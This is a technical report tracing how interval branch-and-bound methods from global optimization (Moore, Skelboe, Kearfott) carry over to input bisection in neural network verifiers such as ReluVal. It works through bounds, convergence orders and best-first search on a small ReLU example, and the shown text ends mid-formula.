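# Interval branch-and-bound and the origins of input bisection in neural network verification

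## Bounding a function on a box

Interval branch-and-bound finds the smallest value that a function takes on a box and proves that no smaller value exists there. A box is a product of closed intervals, one for each input variable, so it is a segment in one dimension and a rectangle in two. The method computes a guaranteed lower bound for the function over the box. If that bound is too loose, the method cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half. Ramon Moore first described this use of interval arithmetic in a 1962 Stanford technical report, and his 1966 book *Interval Analysis* made it widely known, as Madsen and Skelboe recount in *The Early Days of Interval Global Optimization*.

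Neural network verification is a much younger field with a similar task. A trained network is a function with known coefficients, and the people who deploy it may want a proof that its output stays within safe limits for every input in some region, including inputs nobody tested. Some verifiers look for such a proof by input bisection: they bound the output over a box of inputs and halve the range of one input whenever the bound isn't enough for a proof. The method is in current use. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that bounds tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. The procedure closely resembles Moore's, which raises the question of how much verification researchers took from the older field and how much they developed independently.

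### Minimizing and verifying

The minimization problem is to find the least value f* that a function f of n real variables takes on a box X. Kearfott (1992), in *An Interval Branch and Bound Algorithm for Bound Constrained Optimization Problems*, aims to find all global minima "with certainty", even on a machine with finite precision. Such a machine cannot in general represent f* exactly, so a solution is a pair of numbers L and U with L ≤ f* ≤ U and U − L smaller than some tolerance, usually with a list of small boxes that together are guaranteed to contain every point where the minimum occurs.

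U is easy to compute because the value of f at any point of X is an upper bound on f*, and an ordinary descent method will often find a good one. L is harder because f must be at least L at all of the infinitely many points of X, which no amount of sampling can establish.

Given a network with output f, a box X of inputs and a threshold c, the verification problem is to prove that f(x) ≥ c for every x in X. Most of the networks in question are ReLU networks. In the notation of *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), each layer takes the vector z from the previous layer, computes Wz + b with a fixed matrix W and fixed vector b, and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is relu(t) = max(t, 0), applied to each component separately, and the output layer usually omits it. The network is then continuous and piecewise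 linear, which means the box can be divided into polyhedra on each of which f is a linear function plus a constant.

Real networks usually have several outputs, and the properties to be verified usually combine several conditions. An image classifier, for instance, has one score per class, and the correct class must keep the highest score under small changes to the image. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) expresses such conditions as extra layers of the network. One layer subtracts one score from another, or subtracts a threshold, and further layers take the maximum of conditions joined by "or" and the minimum of those joined by "and". The final output is a single number whose sign shows whether the property holds.

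A lower bound L on f* solves the verification problem once it reaches the threshold c, because then f(x) ≥ f* ≥ L ≥ c for every x in X. L does not have to be close to f*. If the true minimum is 8 and the threshold is 7, any lower bound from 7 to 8 will do. Sharpening it further is useful only for finding the margin of safety, which is the use Bunel and colleagues see for the exact minimum. If f* is below c, the property is false, and any point in X with f(x) < c proves it. If f* equals c, the lower bound must be exact.

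Conversely, Li and colleagues turn their verifier into a minimizer by running a gradient search on each sub-box. The searches give upper bounds on the minimum, and the program discards every sub-box whose lower bound exceeds the lowest of these.

### Interval arithmetic

Lower bounds come from computing with intervals in place of numbers. Kearfott and Kreinovich, in *Applications of Interval Computations*, give the rules for arithmetic:

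- [a₁, a₂] + [b₁, b₂] = [a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂]
- [a₁, a₂] − [b₁, b₂] = [a₁ − b₂, a₂ − b₁]
- [a₁, a₂] · [b₁, b₂] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂
- 1 / [b₁, b₂] = [1/b₂, 1/b₁], provided that the interval does not contain 0

Each rule gives exactly the set of possible results when the two operands vary independently within their intervals. ReLU networks also need the rule relu([a₁, a₂]) = [relu(a₁), relu(a₂)], which holds because relu never decreases. Of the other rules, they use only addition and multiplication by a fixed weight, which swaps the ends of the interval if the weight is negative.

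These rules assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, which can move an endpoint inward past its true value. Outward rounding prevents this by moving every lower end down and every upper end up to the next number the machine can represent. A machine that kept two decimals would store 1/3 as [0.33, 0.34]. The interval is slightly too wide but still contains the exact result, which is why Kearfott (1998), in *Interval Analysis: Unconstrained and Constrained Optimization*, considers such computations as rigorous as a mathematical proof. Outward rounding accounts for rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic, but most verifiers still assume that the network itself runs in exact real numbers, as Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

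Replacing each operation in a formula for f with its interval version gives the natural extension F. Evaluating F on a box X gives an interval F(X) that contains every value f takes on X, because each intermediate interval contains every possible value of the corresponding quantity. Any rule with this guarantee is an inclusion function, and the natural extension is the simplest one. The lower end of F(X) is a valid L. For a network, computing F(X) takes roughly as much work as two ordinary evaluations, one for each end of the interval.

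### The dependency problem

The guarantee says nothing about how tight the interval is. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, introduced ReluVal, the neural verifier that offers the most points of comparison with the older field, and they explained it with a network small enough to check by hand. One input, x, is the distance to an intruding aircraft and lies between 4 and 6. The other, y, is the angle of its approach and lies between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons feed one output, a steering angle:

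f(x, y) = relu(2x + 3y) − relu(x − y) on [4, 6] × [1, 5].

Steering angles below 7 are unsafe, so the property is f ≥ 7.

The natural extension puts 2x + 3y in [8, 12] + [3, 15] = [11, 27] and x − y in [4, 6] − [1, 5] = [−1, 5]. Applying relu leaves [11, 27] as it is and turns [−1, 5] into [0, 5]. The difference is [6, 27], whose lower end is less than 7, so this calculation proves nothing about the property.

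The property is still true. Since 2x + 3y is positive everywhere on the box, its relu has no effect. Where x ≥ y, the function is (2x + 3y) − (x − y) = x + 4y, and where x < y it is 2x + 3y. Both expressions increase with x and y, so the true range is [8, 26], with the minimum at the corner (4, 1) and the maximum at (6, 5). The natural extension's lower bound is 2 too low and its upper bound is 1 too high.

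The false value 6 is 11 − 5. The left neuron outputs 11 only at x = 4, y = 1, and the right neuron outputs 5 only at x = 6, y = 1. No input has x equal to both 4 and 6, but interval subtraction uses only the two intervals and doesn't account for both depending on the same x. Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as if they were independent variables, which is called the dependency problem. Wang and colleagues also give a simpler example. The function 2x − x is just x, with range [0, 1] on [0, 1], but its natural extension there is [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2].

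The overestimate thus depends on how the function is written as well as on the function itself. Rewriting 2x − x as x removes it, and in general a continuous formula in which each variable occurs only once has no dependency error. Networks rarely allow such a rewriting, because every neuron in a fully connected layer takes every output of the previous layer as input. The collision-avoidance networks on which Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal have six hidden layers of fifty neurons. If we ignored the relus and multiplied everything out, the formula for each output would contain each input 50⁶ times, or more than fifteen billion, once for each path between them.

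A fast and exact alternative is unlikely to exist. Finding the tightest possible interval is NP-hard even for polynomials in several variables, according to *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017), and Bunel and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is also NP-hard. Both fields therefore need a way to handle bounds that are too loose.

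### Bound or bisect

What they do is make the box smaller. On a narrow box the contradictory values of x that the dependency problem combines cannot be far apart, so they do less damage. Cutting the example at x = 5 gives these intervals:

| Quantity | x in [4, 6] | x in [4, 5] | x in [5, 6] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3y | [11, 27] | [11, 25] | [13, 27] |
| x − y | [−1, 5] | [−1, 4] | [0, 5] |
| Natural extension of f | [6, 27] | [7, 25] | [8, 27] |
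| True range of f | [8, 26] | [8, 25] | [9, 26] |

Every input lies in one of the two halves, so f lies in the union of [7, 25] and [8, 27], which is [7, 27]. The lower bound has risen from 6 to 7, which is enough to prove the property. The proof took three interval evaluations and one cut, and it did not require finding the true minimum, which is 8. If the property had been f > 7, the bound on the left half would not have proved it, and the procedure would have had to cut that half again.

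Written out for the verification problem, the loop is short:

1. Put the box X on a list.
2. Take a box from the list and compute a lower bound for f on it. If the bound is at least c, discard the box, because the property holds there.
3. Otherwise evaluate f at some point of the box, such as its midpoint. If the value is below c, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise halve the box along one of its sides, put both halves on the list and return to step 2.

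The proof is complete when the list is empty, and whether that happens depends on the inclusion function. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) states that the natural extension converges to the true range as the box shrinks to a point. Its convergence order describes how fast. So if f* is strictly above c, every sufficiently small box passes the test in step 2, and the loop finishes, provided that the cuts eventually narrow every side. In practice the loop may reach a time limit first, and then the answer is "unknown".

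The only change needed for minimization is to replace the fixed threshold with the best function value found so far. *Certified Global Minima for a Benchmark of Difficult Optimization Problems* (2020) has a small example, f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² on [−1, 4]. The natural extension gives [−64, 256], while the true range is [−4, 192]. Since f(1) = −3, the minimum is at most −3. On the piece [3, 4] the natural extension gives [17, 220], which is wider than the true range of [45, 192], but 17 is above −3, so the piece cannot contain a minimizer and can be discarded. To turn the minimizer into a verifier, Bunel and colleagues simply start the same loop with the best value set to the threshold, which is 0 in their formulation.

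A verifier can eventually discard every box if there is some slack between f* and c. A minimizer is always left with some small boxes, because it cannot use this comparison to discard the box that contains the minimizing point. A valid lower bound on that box never exceeds f*, and so never exceeds the best value found.

The standing objection to these methods is the amount of computation they require. Cutting each of n sides into N equal parts produces Nⁿ boxes, so five inputs with a hundred parts per side would require ten billion evaluations. Madsen and Skelboe regard this uniform subdivision, which appears in Moore's book, as mainly of theoretical interest. The loop requires fewer evaluations because it cuts only unsettled boxes, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially with n.

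For networks with thousands of inputs, verifiers therefore often split on unstable ReLU neurons instead. A ReLU neuron is unstable when its input can be negative or positive within the current box, as x − y can on [4, 6] × [1, 5]. A verifier can treat the two signs as separate cases, and in this example the function is linear in each case. Bisecting an input sometimes makes a neuron stable too, since x − y is never negative on the half with x in [5, 6]. Unlike splitting on neurons, input bisection doesn't rely on the network's structure. It requires only a function, a box and a way to bound the function on that box, which is the setting interval analysts had been working in since the 1960s.

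### Inherited, reinvented, unused

Interval analysts added many techniques to the basic loop, and this report classifies each one by its relation to neural verifiers. A technique is *inherited* if a verifier's paper adopts it and cites the interval source, *reinvented* if the paper arrives at the same construction without that citation, and *unused* if neural verifiers appear to have no counterpart.

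The labels "inherited" and "reinvented" are based on citations, which are imperfect evidence. People sometimes know a textbook well and don't cite it, so "reinvented" describes what was cited, not what anyone had read. No citation supports the label "unused", and one overlooked paper could prove it wrong.

By this test, the dependency problem is inherited, because Wang and colleagues use the interval field's name for it and cite *Introduction to Interval Analysis*, the 2009 textbook by Moore, Kearfott and Michael Cloud. Bunel and colleagues cite a paper from the interval literature for interval arithmetic, but for branch-and-bound they cite Ailsa Land and Alison Doig's 1960 work on integer programming, which is two years older than Moore's report. That work is a suitable source for the general idea of splitting and pruning, but it is not an interval source, so citing it does not make the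 interval version of the loop count as inherited.

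## Inclusion functions and how fast their error shrinks

The loop of bounding and bisecting runs longer when each bisection improves the bound less. In the example network, one bisection raised the lower bound from 6 to 7, which happened to be enough. Interval analysts can predict how fast the bound improves from the way an inclusion function computes its intervals, and they know how to make it improve much faster for smooth functions. ReLU networks aren't smooth where a neuron switches on or off, so the faster rate fails there.

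### Isotonicity and convergence order

A function F is an inclusion function for f if, for every box X, F(X) contains f(X), the set of values that f takes on X. The width w of an interval is its upper end minus its lower end, and the width of a box is the width of its longest side.

An inclusion function F is isotonic if F(Y) lies inside F(X) whenever the box Y lies inside the box X. The operations of interval arithmetic all have this property, so the natural extension has it too. If F is isotonic, bisecting a box can never make the bound worse. Wang and colleagues also use this property to prove that the natural extension of a ReLU network is an inclusion function.

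The error of F on X is its excess width, w(F(X)) − w(f(X)). Ibraev (2001), in *A new parallel method for verified global optimization*, defines F to have convergence order α if there is a constant K with

w(F(X)) − w(f(X)) ≤ K · w(X)^α

for all sufficiently small boxes X, and the same K must work for all of them. Halving the box halves the right-hand side if α is 1 and quarters it if α is 2.

An inclusion function F is Lipschitz if w(F(X)) ≤ L · w(X) for some constant L. Tapamo Kahou (2005) points out in *Some new Acceleration Mechanisms in Verified Global Optimization* that this condition limits the width of the whole interval F(X), whereas the order concerns only the excess. Since the excess can't be larger than the whole width, a Lipschitz inclusion function has order at least 1.

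### Why the natural extension has order 1

To see that the natural extension is Lipschitz, we can follow the widths through the formula. Adding two intervals adds their widths. Multiplying an interval by a weight a multiplies its width by |a|, and relu never increases a width. Multiplying two intervals A and B gives a width of at most |A|·w(B) + |B|·w(A), where |A| is the largest absolute value in A. Each step therefore stretches widths by a limited factor, and a formula has finitely many steps. (Some operations break the argument at particular points. The square root is infinitely steep at 0, for instance.)

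In the example network, f(x, y) = relu(2x + 3y) − relu(x − y), the width of the natural extension is at most (2 + 1)·w(x) + (3 + 1)·w(y), where w(x) and w(y) are the widths of the two sides of the box. On a square box, this bound is 7 times the width of the box, so L = 7.

The order is no better than 1. Where x ≥ y, the function is x + 4y, with true width w(x) + 4·w(y), while the natural extension gives 3·w(x) + 4·w(y). The excess is 2·w(x), so it shrinks only in proportion to the width of x. It comes from the dependency problem, because x appears once with coefficient 2 and once with coefficient −1.

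It's hard to know in advance which way of writing a formula will give the tighter interval. Ibraev compares x² − x with x(x − 1) on [−1, 2], where the true range is [−0.25, 2]. The first gives [−2, 5], which has the better lower bound, and the second gives [−4, 2], which has the better upper bound. Ibraev knows of no general method for choosing between them.

### Centered and mean value forms

A better rate comes from computing f exactly at one point c of the box, usually the midpoint, and using intervals only for the change from there. Moore's centered form does this by rewriting f(x) as f(c) + (x − c)·g(x) and bounding g. The mean value form takes g from the derivative:

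T(X) = f(c) + F′(X) · (X − c),

where F′ is an inclusion function for the derivative f′. By the mean value theorem, f(x) − f(c) equals f′(ξ)·(x − c) for some ξ between c and x, so T(X) contains f(x). With several variables, there is one such product for each partial derivative, and T adds them up.

Take f(x) = x − x² on [0.4, 0.6]. The true range is [0.24, 0.25], with width 0.01. The natural extension gives [0.4, 0.6] − [0.16, 0.36] = [0.04, 0.44], with width 0.4. For the mean value form, the derivative 1 − 2x lies in [−0.2, 0.2], the midpoint is 0.5 and f(0.5) = 0.25. The result is 0.25 + [−0.2, 0.2]·[−0.1, 0.1] = [0.23, 0.27], with width 0.04. Shrinking the interval around 0.5 brings out the two orders:

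| Interval | Width | Excess, natural extension | Excess, mean value form |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| [0.45, 0.55] | 0.1 | 0.1975 | 0.0075 |
| [0.475, 0.525] | 0.05 | 0.099375 | 0.001875 |

Each halving roughly halves the error of the natural extension and exactly quarters that of the mean value form.

The proof that this happens for smooth functions in general is short, and one line of it matters later for networks. Let F′(X) = [a, b], let w be the width of X, and let M be the larger of |a| and |b|. With c at the midpoint, X − c is [−w/2, w/2], so T(X) has width M·w. Suppose that M = b (the other case is a mirror image). Between the two ends of X, f rises by at least a·w, so the true range is at least that wide. The excess is therefore at most b·w − a·w, or

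excess of T on X ≤ w(F′(X)) · w(X).

If F′ is Lipschitz, the first factor shrinks in proportion to w(X), and the product shrinks like w(X)². Ibraev gives this Lipschitz condition for order 2. Adding a second-derivative term, as in a Taylor form, doesn't by itself raise the order.

Madsen and Skelboe prefer the mean value form to Moore's original centered form because it is straightforward to derive and its partial derivatives can also be used to find where f is monotone, without extra computation. Skelboe used the mean value form in 1979 to find the worst-case frequency response of two electrical filters, one with three uncertain quantities and one with four.

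Replacing derivatives with slopes narrows the interval further. A slope of f with respect to c is a function s with f(x) − f(c) = s(x)·(x − c), so it describes only changes measured from c. For x − x² and c = 0.5, the slope is 0.5 − x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1] on the interval above, half the width of the derivative's range. The resulting bound is [0.24, 0.26], which has width 0.02. Slopes can also be defined for functions that have no derivative at some points, which Tapamo Kahou counts as one of their advantages.

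A higher-order form can still give looser bounds than the natural extension on a wide box. For x² − x on [−1, 3], Tapamo Kahou gets [−3, 10] from the natural extension and [−10, 10] from the mean value form, because the derivative varies too much over that interval. Tapamo Kahou's program uses centered forms only on boxes narrower than 1/2.

Even on a small box, the centered form can give looser bounds than the natural extension. In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) bound (x₁ + x₂)² on a square of width 0.2. The natural extension gives the exact range, [0, 0.04], because the sum x₁ + x₂ appears only once. The centered form gives [−0.08, 0.08]. It also takes about eight times as long as the natural extension to bound this function and a second one together.

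Since both intervals are valid, a program can compute both and take their intersection, which is also valid. In *Empirical Evaluation of Innovations in Interval Branch and Bound Algorithms*, which concerns systems of equations, Kearfott (1997) saves time by trying the natural extension first. A box contains no solution if the interval for one of the equations excludes 0. The algorithm computes the slope-based form, which takes longer to compute, only if the natural extension fails to rule out the box.

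### The mean value form on the example network

The example network has no derivative where x = y, so the mean value theorem doesn't apply directly. The mean value form still works as long as F′ contains the gradients of all the linear pieces. This is because a straight line from c to any other point of the box crosses finitely many pieces, and the change in f along it is the average gradient times the displacement. For an unstable neuron, relu contributes a derivative of either 0 or 1, so the interval [0, 1] covers both.

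On [4, 6] × [1, 5] the midpoint is (5, 3), where f = 19 − 2 = 17. The neuron computing 2x + 3y is always active and the one computing x − y is unstable. The partial derivative in x therefore lies in 2 − [0, 1] = [1, 2], and the one in y lies in 3 + [0, 1] = [3, 4]. The mean value form gives

17 + [1, 2]·[−1, 1] + [3, 4]·[−2, 2] = 17 + [−2, 2] + [−8, 8] = [7, 27].

This proves that f ≥ 7 without the cut that the natural extension needed.

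In ReluVal, Wang and colleagues compute gradient intervals of this kind by a backward pass through the network. They use them to decide which input to bisect and to detect monotone inputs, but don't describe using them in a mean value form. Lipschitz-based certificates like those Murray studies are closer to a mean value form, since they bound the change in output from a known input by a constant times the distance from that input.

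### Moore's subdivision theorem and ReluVal's proof

An inclusion function of order 1 is enough to make bisection converge. Moore proved this in 1966 for uniform subdivision, which cuts each side of the box X into N equal parts to give Nⁿ smaller boxes, and Madsen and Skelboe restate his theorem. The union of the natural extension's intervals over these boxes equals the true range plus an error interval of width at most K·w(X)/N, where K is a constant.

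This is because the lower end of the union comes from a single small box. The true values on that box belong to f(X), so the lower end can fall below the true minimum by at most the excess on that box, whose width is 1/N of the original. The same holds at the upper end. The centered form improves the error to order 1/N², which reduces the number of boxes needed for an error of ε from about (K/ε)ⁿ to about (K/ε)^(n/2).

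For the example network, the union is [8 − 2/N, 26 + 2/N] for every N ≥ 2, with an error of exactly 4/N. Four boxes (N = 2) give [7, 27], and a hundred (N = 10) give [7.8, 26.2].

Wang and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for neural networks. They first show that relu satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and conclude that the natural extension of the whole network does too, with some constant L. A piece with 1/N of the original width then gets an interval of width at most L·w(X)/N, and the excess on that piece can't be larger. An error of this size can occur at each end of the union, so the total is at most

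2L · w(X)/N.

This is Moore's bound with K replaced by 2L, and the paper inherited it from him. The paper cites Moore, Kearfott and Cloud's textbook for the Lipschitz property and isotonicity, though not for the theorem itself, and its symbols for the pieces, the refined function and the error closely match Moore's. In the same year, *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) also proved that, for a class of activation functions, the interval extension of a network is isotonic and Lipschitz.

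ReluVal's version of Moore's union contains an indexing slip. Moore's union has a separate index for each variable, so it covers all Nⁿ boxes. For a network with d inputs, Wang and colleagues write a union over i from 1 to d and j from 1 to N, where piece (i, j) is the j-th part of the range of input i. This gives d·N pieces, each an interval for a single input, but the network needs an interval for every input.

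Letting the other inputs keep their full ranges does not fix this. In the example, one of these slices has y in [1, 1 + 4/N] and x in all of [4, 6], and the natural extension gives it a lower bound of 11 − 5 = 6. The slice at the other end of y's range has an upper bound of 27. Neither bound depends on N, so the union is always [6, 27].

The proof holds if the union is taken over all N^d boxes. This must be what the paper means, because it later equates the N-fold subdivision with bisection to a depth of d·log₂N, which produces N^d boxes. The error in the formula doesn't affect the soundness of the verifier.

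Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that falls in proportion to 1/N. This is weaker than their description of the result, which is that the error becomes at least N times smaller. In their own example, going from N = 1 to N = 2 reduces the error only from 3 to 2. The limit is also too loose to be a good guide to how long the procedure will take. With L = 7 and a box of width 4, it is 56/N, fourteen times the actual error.

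### What changes at a kink

The network relu(x) + relu(−x) computes the absolute value of x, which has a kink at 0. On [−h, h] its true range is [0, h]. The natural extension gives [0, h] + [0, h] = [0, 2h]. For the mean value form, the derivative lies in [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] and the value at the midpoint is 0, so the result is [−1, 1]·[−h, h] = [−h, h]. Both intervals have an excess of h, which is half the width of the box for every h, so neither form does better than order 1.

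The inequality from the order-2 proof explains why. The excess is at most w(F′(X))·w(X), and for a smooth function both factors shrink with the box. At a kink where the derivative jumps from −1 to 1, F′(X) has width 2 on every box that contains the kink, so only w(X) shrinks.

The two forms overestimate the range at opposite ends here, so their intersection happens to be exact. In general, though, intersecting them doesn't improve the order of convergence. If we add x to the function, the true range becomes [0, 2h], the natural extension gives [−h, 3h] and the mean value form gives [−2h, 2h]. Their intersection, [−h, 2h], still has an excess of h.

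On a box without unstable neurons, the mean value form is exact, up to rounding, while the natural extension still has its first-order error. The network is linear there, so F′(X) is a single vector and the excess is zero by the same inequality. Cutting both sides of [4, 6] × [1, 5] in half gives four boxes, and only [4, 5] × [3, 5] has an unstable neuron. The mean value form gives [15.5, 25.5] on that box and is exact on the other three. The union of the four results is [8, 26], which is the true range over the original box. The natural extension gives [7, 27] from the same four boxes.

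Kinks matter even if they are rare. A linear function has no isolated minimum in the interior of a box, so any such minimum of a ReLU network lies on a kink. The error therefore shrinks at the slow rate near that minimum, where a minimization algorithm has to use its smallest boxes.

Smooth activation functions avoid the problem. For example, tanh(x) + tanh(−x) is always 0. On [−0.1, 0.1], its natural extension gives about [−0.2, 0.2], while the mean value form gives about [−0.001, 0.001]. *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (2018) uses tanh networks inside a branch-and-bound optimizer and proves that its convex and concave bounding functions are continuously differentiable.

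### The order of current verifiers' bounds

Instead of using either of these forms, most current verifiers enclose each unstable neuron between two straight lines, which lets them track how the neuron depends on the inputs. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the standard version. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line runs through (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line is λz, where the verifier can tune λ from 0 to 1 to improve the final bound.

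The example network shows the order of these bounds on a square of half-width h centered at (4.5, 4.5), a point on the kink. The true range is [22.5 − 5h, 22.5 + 5h]. The input x − y of the unstable neuron lies in [−2h, 2h], so the upper line is (x − y)/2 + h. Subtracting this from 2x + 3y gives the lower bound 1.5x + 3.5y − h, whose minimum on the square is 22.5 − 6h. The upper bound is exact for any λ, so the excess is h.

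The table compares this with the other two forms, and with a square of the same size around (5.5, 2), where x − y is always positive:

| Bound | Excess around (4.5, 4.5) | Excess around (5.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extension | 2h | 4h |
| Mean value form | 2h | 0 |
| Linear relaxation | h | 0 |

The linear relaxation has half the error at the kink, but its order there is still 1. The same thing happens in larger networks. As a box shrinks around a fixed point without changing shape, it eventually becomes so small that the only neurons that can still be unstable are those whose input is exactly 0 at that point. From then on, halving the box's width halves l and u for each of these neurons, so the upper line keeps its slope and its height at z = 0 halves. If the verifier keeps λ the same, or tunes it equally well each time, the excess halves too. The excess is either zero or proportional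 to the box's width, so convergence is never quadratic.

These bounds can also lose isotonicity. Suppose a verifier sets λ = 1 when u is greater than −l and λ = 0 otherwise. For a single neuron on [−2, 1], it sets λ = 0 and gets the lower bound 0, which is exact. On the smaller interval [−0.9, 1], it sets λ = 1 and gets −0.9, so the smaller box has a worse bound. Tuning λ on each box removes the problem in this case, because λ = 0 is always an option.

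The closest published convergence analysis comes from global optimization. *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (Zha, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways of enclosing a function between simpler ones. McCormick relaxations use a convex function below and a concave function above. For a single ReLU, the concave function is the same upper line that verifiers use. Superposition relaxations, which the paper introduces, use sums of functions that each depend on one variable.

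Zha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The Hausdorff error compares only the ranges, as the excess width does, while the pointwise error is the largest gap between the function and its bounds at any point. For relu(x) + relu(−x) on [−h, h], the linear relaxation with equal values of λ for the two neurons gives the constant bounds 0 and h. These bounds match the range exactly, but at x = 0 the upper bound exceeds the function by h. Branch-and-bound discards boxes based on the range, so a pointwise error need not make it less effective.

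For smooth functions, Zha and colleagues prove that their relaxations can keep quadratic pointwise convergence when one function feeds into another. For |x₁ + x₂|, they find that the error shrinks only linearly around a point on the kink, while elsewhere the relaxation becomes exact on small enough boxes.

To isolate the effect of the kinks, they then train a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons to imitate a smooth test function of two variables with several peaks. For the original function, the error of the piecewise-linear superposition relaxations shrinks quadratically around the highest peak. For the network, both the superposition and the McCormick relaxations lose quadratic convergence around the corresponding peak, in the pointwise and Hausdorff senses. On the full domain, the superposition relaxation has less than half the error of the McCormick relaxation, but its most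 accurate version takes 5,750 microseconds to compute, compared with 37 microseconds for a McCormick relaxation evaluated at one point.

This is strong evidence about close relatives of the verifiers' bounds, but it comes from one network and one point, and Zha and colleagues don't test the verifiers' own relaxations. No published theorem appears to give the convergence order of those relaxations. The closest work in verification is by Jafarpour and colleagues, who study control systems with a neural network as the controller. They cite interval analysis for the definition of an inclusion function and quote its convergence rates, 1 for natural and 2 for derivative-based forms. They also treat the output of CROWN, the bounding algorithm from which alpha-beta-CROWN takes its name, as an inclusion function for the network. They state that CROWN's computation grows as k²M³ for k layers of M neurons,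 but give no convergence rate for it. As far as the published work shows, nobody has used convergence order to compare the bounds of network verifiers.

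## Best-first search in the Moore–Skelboe algorithm

Moore's uniform subdivision cuts every part of the box equally finely, so doubling N multiplies the number of evaluations by 2ⁿ. Most of that work is unnecessary if we only want a lower bound, because the lower end of Moore's union depends only on the box with the smallest lower bound, and refining any other box does not change it.

### From uniform subdivision to a search

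Stig Skelboe turned this observation into an algorithm in the 1974 paper *Computation of Rational Interval Functions*. As Madsen and Skelboe recount, the algorithm refines Moore's union for N = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and at each doubling computes only the intervals that can affect the union's two endpoints. The boxes that matter for the minimum and the maximum usually coincide only in the first few rounds, so Skelboe searched for the two separately, one after the other. This repeats a few evaluations, but it simplifies the program and saves memory, which was the original purpose.

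Moore visited Copenhagen in 1975 to discuss the method and published an extension in 1976. Because only one box determines the bound at any moment, Moore wanted to bound that box as accurately as possible. He added the centered form, as well as derivative-based tests that discard or shrink a box without splitting it.

The basic method is now called the Moore–Skelboe algorithm. Kearfott, in *A Review of Techniques in the Verified Solution of Constrained Global Optimization*, describes it as keeping a single list of boxes in order of increasing lower bound. The algorithm removes the first box, bisects it along its widest side and inserts both halves into the list in order. Always taking the box with the smallest lower bound is called best-first search.

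In van Emden and Moa's version of the algorithm (*Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic*), the loop stops when the inclusion function's interval on the first box is narrow enough. This interval always contains the minimum f*. Its lower end is the smallest bound on the list, so it can't exceed f*, and its upper end is at least as large as some value of f, so it can't be less than f*.

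A user may ask for more accuracy than the machine can deliver. Van Emden and Moa's "Consolation Prize Algorithm" therefore also stops when the first box is so small that no machine number lies strictly between the ends of any side. They prove that the lower bound is then the best obtainable from the given formula and arithmetic.

### The cut-off test

The basic algorithm keeps every box it creates. Ichida and Fujii added the rule that discards a box if its lower bound is above U, the best function value found so far. This is the cut-off test, also called the midpoint test because U often comes from evaluating f at the midpoints of boxes. With it, the algorithm is:

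1. Put the box X on the list with its lower bound, and set U to the value of f at its midpoint.
2. Take the box with the smallest lower bound, L. Then L ≤ f* ≤ U.
3. If U − L is at most the tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise bisect the box along its widest side. Compute a lower bound on each half, evaluate f at each midpoint, and reduce U if either value is smaller.
5. Discard each half whose lower bound exceeds U, put the rest on the list and return to step 2.

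In best-first order, discarding boxes whose lower bound exceeds U saves memory but does not reduce the number of bisections. Some box on the list always contains a minimizer, so the smallest lower bound is at most f*, which is at most U, and a box with a bound above U never reaches the front. Tapamo Kahou's program uses this fact and leaves such boxes on the list, because it stores the list in a heap, a data structure that finds the smallest element quickly but is slow to search for all the large ones.

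When boxes are processed in other orders, the cut-off test prevents unnecessary bisections. A variant known as "Hansen's algorithm" takes the widest box first and applies the test to the entire list whenever U improves. Ichida's version tests only the new halves. Kearfott points out that the name "Hansen's algorithm" is misleading, because Eldon Hansen's own programs take the box with the smallest lower bound first. Hansen and Walster found this much better than ordering by size.

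### The search on the example network

We can follow the algorithm on f(x, y) = relu(2x + 3y) − relu(x − y) over [4, 6] × [1, 5], using the natural extension and cutting x when the sides are equal:

| Cut | Box and place of the cut | Lower bounds of the halves | Smallest bound L | Best value U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 6 | 17 |
| 1 | [4, 6] × [1, 5] at y = 3 | 6 and 14 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | [4, 6] × [1, 3] at x = 5 | 7 and 8 | 7 | 12.5 |
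| 3 | [4, 5] × [1, 3] at y = 2 | 7 and 11 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 4 | [4, 5] × [1, 2] at x = 4.5 | 7.5 and 8 | 7.5 | 10.25 |

The cut-off test discards the half with bound 14 after the first cut and the half with bound 11 after the third. The search closes in on the corner (4, 1), where the minimum is 8. Cutting y doesn't improve the bound here, while each cut of x halves its distance from 8. (Choosing x for the very first cut would have given 7 immediately.)

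After 2k cuts the bound is 8 − 2/2ᵏ. Each cut takes two interval evaluations, so getting within 2/1024 of the minimum takes 20 cuts and 41 evaluations, including the one for the original box. Uniform subdivision gives the bound 8 − 2/N, so the same accuracy requires N = 1024 and more than a million evaluations.

### What the search costs

As noted earlier, uniform subdivision with the centered form takes about (K₁/ε)^(n/2) interval evaluations for an accuracy of ε, where K₁ is a constant that depends on the function. For Skelboe's search, Madsen and Skelboe give the number as

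K₂ · 2ⁿ · log₂(K₁/ε),

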